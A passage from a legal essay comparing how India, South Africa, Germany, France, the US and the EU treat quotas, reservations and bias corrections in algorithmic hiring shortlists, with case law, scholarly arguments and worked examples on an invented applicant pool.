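The courts have not settled how to count someone who belongs to two horizontal groups. Suppose there are two posts, with a minimum of one woman and one disabled person. A disabled woman has the highest marks, a man without a disability comes second and a woman without a disability comes third. If the disabled woman counts towards both minimums, the man gets the other post. If she counts towards only one, the third-placed woman gets it. Sönmez and Yenmez prefer to count each person once, partly because the calculation is simpler. Aygün and Turhan show that counting a person towards every group selects candidates with higher marks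 but can help fewer members of the protected groups. The state of Odisha requires the second method, while other authorities choose for themselves.

### Indian shortlists and software

A later case, the Supreme Court of India's *Rajasthan High Court v. Rajat Yadav* (2025), concerned the High Court administration's shortlist for 2,756 clerical jobs. After a written test, the administration invited five candidates per vacancy to a typing test, using a separate list for each category. The cutoff was 196.3 marks on the general list and 230.4 on the OBC list, so some OBC candidates could be excluded despite scoring higher than general candidates who advanced.

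The High Court's judges ruled against their own administration, ordering it to fill the open shortlist first, from candidates of every category, and then draw up the reserved lists from those who remained. The Supreme Court upheld the order and confirmed that the open category is open to all even at the shortlisting stage (Mittal, 2026, *Reserved Category Candidates Scoring Above Open Cut-Off Entitled To Open Category Posts*). According to the legal news site Verdictum, the Court relied on this ruling again in 2026 when it decided appeals by the Airports Authority of India.

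One limit is that candidates who have used a relaxed standard, such as a lower pass mark, cannot then claim an open post. NDTV's *What Supreme Court's Latest Verdict On Reservations Means For General Candidates* says the Court reaffirmed this rule in January 2026. The second limit concerns preliminary tests whose marks do not count later. Earlier rulings had let recruiters keep the categories apart in such tests. In this case the written test supplied 300 of the 400 marks in the final assessment, a fact the Court stressed, according to *Meritorious SC/ST/OBC Candidates Must Be Treated as Open Category for Unreserved Posts*.

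A public recruiter could program the approved procedure exactly, because its steps are fixed. With a 40% minimum for women and no caste reservations, the procedure would select the same 12 men and 8 women from the invented pool as the fixed quota. FA\*IR would not comply with that minimum, because it accepts a shortage of women that chance could explain. Software that only ranks people within their own category would repeat Rajasthan's mistake.

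No Indian court appears to have ruled on reservations applied to a machine-learning score, so all of this is inference from cases about exam marks. Software that screens résumés before an exam might fall under the earlier rulings on preliminary tests, and a rejected applicant could also challenge the score as arbitrary. Private employers are outside the reservation system, but one that set aside places for women would have to consider the Code on Wages, which bans sex discrimination in recruitment.

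### Goals without quotas in South Africa

South Africa's Constitution permits measures to advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. *Designated Employers, People with Disabilities and Sectoral Targets* (van de Rheede, 2026) calls this substantive equality, which accepts that removing the effects of discrimination takes remedial measures. The Employment Equity Act of 1998 puts the idea into practice for citizens who are black, female or disabled. "Black" includes people whom South African law classes as African, Coloured (mostly of mixed ancestry) or Indian.

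Section 15(3) of the Act allows an employer's plan to include preferential treatment and numerical goals but not quotas, as Bizcommunity's *Targets and quotas* explains. A preferred candidate must be suitably qualified, which can include being able to learn the job within a reasonable time. Unlike the European Court of Justice, the Act does not require a near tie between candidates, so a woman in band B might lawfully be chosen over a man in band A.

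The Constitutional Court first considered the limit on quotas in *South African Police Service v. Solidarity obo Barnard* (2014). Renate Barnard, a white police captain, twice came top in interviews for the same post. The national commissioner left it vacant because white women were already over-represented at that level. The Court upheld the decision. It described quotas as rigid and numerical goals as flexible, and warned that employers must not pursue goals so rigidly that they become quotas.

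Two years later, the Constitutional Court of South Africa tested that distinction in *Solidarity v Department of Correctional Services* (2016). The prison service had refused to promote several Coloured employees in the Western Cape because its plan, which used national figures, treated Coloured people as over-represented. Coloured people are about 9% of the national population but roughly half of the province's, so the national benchmark would give them about 2 of 20 posts and the provincial one about 10.

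The majority found that the plan was not a quota, because it allowed managers to deviate from the numbers, for example to appoint people with scarce skills. It also extended what it called the *Barnard* principle, so that an employer may turn down a candidate from any group that is already adequately represented, including African, Coloured and Indian candidates. But it found that the department had acted unlawfully by ignoring the regional population, and most of the Coloured applicants won, while a white applicant lost.

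Acting Justice Nugent argued in a dissent, published as *Judge Nugent questions majority's insistence*, that the plan was in effect a quota. Leon (2016), in *Draft Mining Charter demands rigid racial quotas*, read the judgment as confirming that rigid quotas are unconstitutional, while Daily Maverick's *Constitutional Court* (2016) read it as allowing strict adherence to targets. Both readings are defensible because the majority kept the ban on quotas but required little flexibility, so a plan could pass by listing exceptions that managers seldom use.

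Labour courts may be applying the ban more strictly to individual decisions. In *Solidarity obo Benjamin*, the same department refused to promote a woman it had rated the best candidate, because promoting her would not have fitted its plan. The Labour Court set the decision aside. Polity's *Labour Court warns against rigid application of employment equity targets* (2026) presents the ruling as a warning about rigid targets in promotions.

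### The sector targets of 2025

Employers used to set their own goals. Moonstone's *High Court dismisses bid to halt race and gender targets* reports that section 15A of the Act has let the employment minister set targets for whole sectors since 1 January 2025. The minister published targets for 18 sectors in April 2025. They cover the upper levels of an employer's workforce, from skilled technical staff to top management, and generally apply to employers with at least 50 employees.

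Those employers must adopt a five-year plan starting on 1 September 2025. *New Employment Equity Regulations and sectoral numerical targets* (Katz, 2025) reports that the targets include 3% for disabled people and that an employer needs a certificate of compliance to do business with the state. An employer that misses a target can still comply if it has a justifiable reason, such as too few vacancies or too few suitably qualified applicants.

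The employers' and business groups NEASA and Sakeliga asked the High Court in Pretoria to suspend the targets and lost in August 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal refused them leave to appeal. The Constitutional Court then dismissed their application with costs because it had no reasonable prospect of success, as Joburg ETC's *Labour minister to implement employment equity targets after ConCourt dismisses challenge* (2026) reports. These decisions concerned only the request for a suspension. The groups also want the courts to declare section 15A unconstitutional, and no court appears to have ruled on that.

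An employer could have software compare its workforce with the sector target and show recruiters where the gaps are. Requiring 8 women on every shortlist of 20 would be riskier, because the targets apply to the workforce over five years and a fixed rule leaves no room to deviate. The court in *Solidarity* upheld the plan because managers could depart from it, so the software would need at least an override. *Benjamin* suggests that someone should consider using the override in each case. A recruiter who did so might still lawfully choose 12 men and 8 women. No South African court appears to have decided a case on such software.

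### Disability quotas in Germany and France

Germany and France set disability quotas for an employer's whole workforce and charge the employer a levy for each person it falls short. The quotas don't give any particular applicant a right to a job or require any single selection to include a set number of disabled people.

In Germany, employers with at least 20 jobs must fill 5% of them with severely disabled people. Under the rates introduced in 2025, larger employers that fall short pay a monthly levy for each unfilled place, ranging from €155 if they have reached at least 3% to €815 if they employ no severely disabled people. France sets a 6% quota for disabled workers at employers with at least 20 staff. Its annual charge for each unfilled place is 400 to 600 times the hourly minimum wage, depending on the employer's size, and rises to 1,500 times for an employer that has done nothing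 to meet the quota for more than three years.

A company with 200 employees, 6 of them disabled, would be 4 disabled employees short of the quota in Germany and owe about €7,400 a year. In France it would be 6 short and owe about €28,500 before deductions, at the 2025 hourly minimum wage of €11.88. In either country, it could close the gap by hiring disabled people for any of its vacancies or by keeping employees who become disabled.

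EU law lets member states adopt special measures for disabled workers, so an employer in either country could probably have its software guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum requirements. This is again an inference, since no court appears to have ruled on it. The employer would also need a lawful basis for using health data. German public employers must already interview severely disabled applicants unless they clearly lack the qualifications for the job. If the employer in the invented example were a German public authority, software that stopped at the top 20 could break that rule. The employer would probably have to interview all three disabled applicants in band C, who each have a 25% chance of being qualified, and it could add them to the list without removing anyone.

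## Whether correcting a biased algorithm is preferential treatment at all

An employer in the United States or Europe needs a legal exception to prefer members of one group, and the exceptions are narrow. Some scholars argue that correcting a biased algorithm doesn't require an exception, because it isn't a preference for anyone. If they are right, the conditions in *Johnson* and *Abrahamsson* apply to far fewer corrections than employers fear.

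### The argument in five steps

Suppose that the employer in the invented example trained its algorithm on biased reviews, and that all 8 women in band B really belong in band A. The argument would go like this:

1. The employer wants to select the applicants who are most likely to be qualified.
2. Its algorithm underrates women, so some men rank above women who are just as likely to be qualified.
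3. Those men owe their advantage to an error, and nobody is entitled to keep such an advantage.
4. The correction removes the error and does nothing else.
5. The employer has therefore treated nobody worse because of their sex, and it needs no exception for affirmative action.

After the correction, band A would contain 16 men and 12 women, and a lottery for the 20 places would select 11.4 men and 8.6 women on average. Daniel could lose his place to Maria, but only in a draw between people with the same chance of being qualified.

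Steps 2 and 4 depend on facts about the algorithm, which an employer can get wrong. Step 3 is a claim about what applicants are entitled to, and courts may reject it.

### Three assumptions about neutrality

Weerts and colleagues think it is a mistake to classify every correction as positive action. People who do so assume that the uncorrected algorithm is neutral, so any change to it must favour someone. That assumption can be wrong about the data, the model or the rule that turns predictions into decisions.

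Data that contain label bias are not neutral. Weerts and colleagues reason that if a recruiter who underrates women is discriminating, so is a model that reproduces the recruiter's decisions. To fix this, the developer has to take sex into account, since ignoring it would leave men with an unfair advantage.

A hiring model that predicts less accurately for one group is not neutral. If a developer can improve the predictions for that group without making them worse for anyone else, doing so gives the group no real preference.

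Even when an algorithm's predictions are accurate, someone has to choose the rule that turns them into decisions. Austria's public employment service used a model to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, then gave less support to people with the best or worst prospects. The service described the system as neutral. Sweden used similar predictions to give extra help to people with the worst prospects.

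The five-step argument is strongest when the data are biased, because in that case there is a fact about who is qualified and the correction brings the scores closer to it. The Austrian example shows only that someone chose the rule, not that anyone benefited from an error. Weerts and colleagues accept that a rule explicitly preferring one group could still be positive action.

Weerts and colleagues also conclude that the line between avoiding discrimination and taking positive action is artificial, because it depends on which state of the world people treat as normal. This is a problem for the five-step argument, which depends on that line. A court that couldn't find one might treat every correction as a preference. They would prefer the law to impose a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, under which an employer might have to justify its label, model and decision rule.

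### The Breeze ruling

An official body accepted much of this argument in a case about the dating app Breeze, which has about 30,000 active users a month in the Netherlands. The app shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. Its algorithm favours profiles that are likely to lead to a match, based partly on what earlier users liked. The algorithm has no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. But most users are light-skinned, and the company believed people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, so it suspected the algorithm was showing dark-skinned users less often.

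The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, whether it could change its matching algorithm. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that the Institute found indirect discrimination in 2023. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute said the company had to remove the discriminatory effect. The Institute added that raising dark-skinned users' match percentages to do so was not positive discrimination, because it gave them a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

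The ruling is relevant to shortlists because Breeze also has limited space. If the app shows one person more often, it has to show someone else less often. The Institute did not think this made the correction a preference. But a user who appears less often loses much less than an applicant who is not given an interview.

The ruling is also advisory, and the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion as fact without testing it. Breeze had asked how far it could go beyond compensating for discrimination. The Institute treated this as another question about preventing the discriminatory effect, so it never set a limit on the size of a correction. The ruling therefore wouldn't help an employer choose between a shortlist with 6 women and one with 8.

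### Using race or sex to build a better model

Kim similarly argues that, under US law, a court should first ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone, and consider the rules on affirmative action only if it does. Suppose supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. An employer that noticed this and dropped the ratings from its training data would be acting with race in mind. White applicants might lose an advantage, but Kim argues that they were never entitled to a biased evaluation.

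Kim finds some support in a footnote in *Bakke*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about university admissions. Justice Powell wrote that if a university considered race only to cure established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance, it might be argued that there was "no 'preference' at all".

Kim also argues that a rejected applicant often can't show what would have happened without the correction, because there is no single correct model to use for comparison. Developers choose the data, the label and the method, and some of the process is random. In one study Kim cites, removing one person from the training data could change the result for someone else. A correction may therefore change an applicant's chances without taking away a place that was clearly theirs, much as wider recruiting does by bringing in more competitors.

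The claim that no single model is correct is hard to reconcile with the five-step argument, because an employer that says men had an unfair advantage needs some idea of the right result. Both can hold if several models are acceptable but a model trained on ratings known to be biased is not. The lack of a single correct model then weakens the rejected man's complaint, but it doesn't help the employer prove that its old model was biased.

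Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends some models that use race or sex to score people, and argues that the law is less of an obstacle to this than many designers assume. Suppose that the most talented students in one community tend to study engineering, while those in another tend to study finance. A model that rewards finance for everyone will miss talent in the first community. A model that takes each applicant's community into account can score the same degree differently. Hellman distinguishes this from setting separate cut-offs.

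Hellman's approach could make the scores more accurate, but it faces legal difficulties in hiring. Bent imagines a city whose written exam predicts performance well for white firefighters but badly for others, and whose field test does the reverse. Weighting the two parts differently by race would still violate section 703(l) of Title VII, which bans adjusting test scores by race or sex. The approach would therefore be risky for a US employer unless its algorithm's score did not count as a "test".

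European law is also strict about using sex to score people. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice rejected using sex as a proxy for life expectancy and driving behaviour when setting insurance premiums. Privacy-Web's *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, says that an algorithm using sex as a variable makes a direct distinction, which is illegal unless a specific exception applies. So Breeze could correct an algorithm that had no ethnicity data, but an employer that gave its algorithm such data might face a harder legal question.

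### The argument that these corrections are preferences

Poe reaches the opposite conclusion about many fairness methods used in hiring. EU law entitles each applicant to an assessment of their own qualifications. If one group has a higher base rate and a developer makes the results equal anyway, the algorithm must overvalue some people and undervalue others because of their group. Poe argues that the effect is the same whether the developer changes the data, the training or the final output.

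The Court of Justice allows tie-break preferences, but Poe points out that a fairness method can destroy the evidence needed to tell whether a tie is real. Suppose a developer builds a preference for women into the training, and this raises Maria's estimated chance of being qualified from 50% to 75%, the same as Daniel's. The software will report a tie, and the person reviewing the two applications will not know that the preference created it. Poe calls such systems "a high-tech evasion" of settled law.

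Poe's argument is strong against a developer who demands equal results without asking why the groups differ. It is weaker when the label the model learns to predict is biased. Poe treats a model's accuracy as a measure of how objective the assessment is, but a model trained on biased reviews counts as accurate when it agrees with them. In that case, some of the group difference Poe wants to preserve may be error.

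Poe also accepts that employers may voluntarily drop neutral criteria that could put one group at a disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues warn that equalising selection rates can overcorrect, because it assumes that bias explains the whole difference in base rates. The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly over how much to trust the original label when nobody has shown whether it is biased.

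In the US, the opposing argument concerns the employer's reasons. On a broad reading of *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's discarded exam results, any step an employer takes to change group outcomes is itself based on group membership, even if the finished algorithm never takes race or sex as an input. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department took this view of neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance.

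Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, want to find a legal basis for fairness methods but think courts will probably treat these methods as affirmative action. They point to a trend in constitutional cases against giving race a formal numerical weight, whatever the purpose. They advise public bodies to justify corrections by measuring specific forms of past discrimination. Kim doubts this would often work, since a public body that gathered evidence of its own discrimination could expect lawsuits over it.

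The broad US argument is simple to apply, but it would stop employers from correcting obvious errors. An employer that discovered its supervisors were underrating Black staff couldn't discard the supervisors' ratings for that reason. Employers would be safer not looking for the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Title VII's aim of encouraging them to examine their own practices.

### Bent's middle position

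Bent agrees with the critics that a group-based constraint is disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. Bent suggests that a court could identify who lost a place because of the constraint by having the algorithm run again without it. Any applicant selected only in the second run would have a strong case that race or sex made the difference.

But Bent thinks many such constraints would be lawful affirmative action under *Weber* and *Johnson*. Bent relies on a federal appeals court's distinction between setting up a procedure in advance to help a whole group and throwing out results because of who did well. An employer that adds a constraint while designing its algorithm is setting up a procedure in advance.

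Bent would let an employer act without the manifest imbalance that those cases require, if tests showed that the unconstrained algorithm would probably produce a disparity large enough to start a disparate-impact case. The employer wouldn't need to consider whether it could defend the disparity. Bent's version therefore doesn't require evidence of bias. In the invented pool, the shortfall of women on the score-only list might be enough, even when the scores are accurate.

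Bent's defence would protect more corrections than Kim's argument, but its legal basis has weakened. Bent drew support from the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, which the agency rescinded in June 2026, and the whole defence would fail if the Supreme Court overruled *Weber* and *Johnson*. Kim's argument doesn't depend on those cases, because Kim holds that some corrections need no defence. But Kim wrote before the Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, and thought any ruling in that case would probably be limited to higher education.

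### Four corrections compared

The disagreement looks different for different corrections. The table gives a rough answer for each of four common ones.

| Correction | Does an identifiable person lose a place because of group? | What the employer needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a biased training label | Probably not | The new label measures the job better |
| Reweighting the training data | Depends on the weights | Accuracy improves, or the weights match what is missing from the data |
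| Choosing the less unequal of two equally accurate models | Disputed | The models really are equally accurate |
| Re-ranking a finished list to reach a number | Yes | How large the bias is and whom it affects |

One way to correct a biased algorithm is to change what it predicts. Kim describes a health-care algorithm that gave extra help to patients with high predicted medical costs. Black patients had used less care than equally ill white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When researchers had the algorithm predict chronic illness instead, its predictions were about as accurate, and the racial gap shrank considerably. An employer could similarly have its algorithm predict a measure of the work itself instead of supervisors' ratings.

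Bent's second run would identify men whom the old model would have selected. But these men lose their places because they do worse on a better measure that applies to everyone, and some women may lose places for the same reason. Poe's argument hardly applies, because nothing forces the groups' results to be equal. The employer also doesn't need to know how large the bias was, as it would if it kept the old ratings and added points to women's. Adding points would be much harder to defend.

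**Reweighting the data.** If past applicants looked like the invented pool, counting every woman three times would change nothing, because men and women in the same band are equally likely to be qualified. Extra weight helps when the same facts predict different things for men and women, and the model has seen too few women to learn this. Some applicants of each sex may then move up or down. Weerts and colleagues warn that such weights can also distort the scores if base rates differ, so the developer should check that about half of the applicants given a 50% chance of being qualified actually are.

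The result is different if the developer gives triple weight only to women recorded as qualified. The 4 qualified women among the 8 in band B would count as 12, and a model that could detect sex would raise its estimate of the chance that a woman in that band is qualified from 50% to 75%. This would be a correction if two out of every three qualified women were missing from the data. If none were missing, it would be a preference, and the men in band A would have good reason to object.

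**Choosing between models.** Suppose two models are each expected to find 15 qualified people, but one selects 4 women and the other selects 6. The employer picks the second because its results are less unequal. At least two men would have had places under the first model, so Bent's approach could identify them if the employer had already planned to use that model. Kim would answer that the men had no right to the first model. If the employer had chosen between the models by tossing a coin, they might still have missed out on those places.

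Kim's answer is better here, particularly if the employer chooses before anyone applies, which *Ricci* seems to allow. The employer needs no proof of bias, but it does need enough data to show that the models are equally good. If it tests a model on 400 past employees and finds it 75% accurate, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so two models that appear tied could still differ in accuracy. Both models could also be equally good at predicting a biased label. And if the employer searches through hundreds of models until it finds one that selects exactly 8 women, it is choosing the model to reach that number.

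If the employer re-ranks the finished score-only list by replacing 4 men with 4 women, anyone can compare the two lists and name the people affected, whom the software chose by sex. Kim accepts that methods designed to reach proportional results are likely illegal, and Weerts and colleagues think European courts would probably reject them too.

The five-step argument can still apply if the employer proves that the women it adds are as likely to be qualified as the men they replace. But the employer would need evidence about those women in particular, or at least about everyone in band B. A general finding that the algorithm underrates women would not be enough, because the error might be in band C.

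### Why a fixed quota is the hardest case

A quota of 8 sets the result without measuring the bias, so it may do more than remove an error. This table shows how many women a corrected score would select on average, depending on how many of the 8 women in band B really belong in band A.

| Underrated women in band B | Women selected by a corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 |
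| 6 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 8.6 |

The quota selects 8 women in every row. If the algorithm underrated 6 or fewer of the 8 women in band B, the quota goes beyond correction and becomes a preference, but if it underrated all 8, the quota doesn't go far enough. The quota also doesn't identify which women were underrated. If 4 were, a lottery within band B will on average give 2 of the 4 extra places to women whose scores were right.

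The employer may not notice when the quota goes further than correcting bias. Suppose it adopts the quota while its algorithm is badly biased and later fixes the training data. The shortlists will still contain 12 men and 8 women, so they won't show that the original reason for the quota has gone. Raghavan and Kim warn in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that tests of equal selection rates raise additional problems when developers build models to pass them, because people can game the tests. A developer could satisfy the quota while leaving a faulty label in place.

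The best reply is that even an employer that can't measure the bias precisely has to estimate it, because leaving the scores alone treats the bias as zero. If the employer knows that its reviews underrate women, a shortlist with 4 women is based on an estimate it knows is wrong. In the models of selection under bias, reserved places can also improve a shortlist even when nobody knows the size of the bias, provided that the groups are equally good.

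This is a good reason to make some correction, but it doesn't justify a quota of any size. Suppose an audit suggests that between 2 and 6 women in band B are underrated. A corrected score would then select between 5.5 and 7.7 women, so a quota of 6 or 7 would fit the evidence and a quota of 8 would exceed it. An employer that chose 8 because women are 40% of applicants would be using a figure that doesn't measure the bias. Even 6 might not satisfy a court that wanted proof about each displaced man, though a low number would be easier to defend than a high one. The employer would do better to use the audit to repair the algorithm and to end the quota once the repair is finished.
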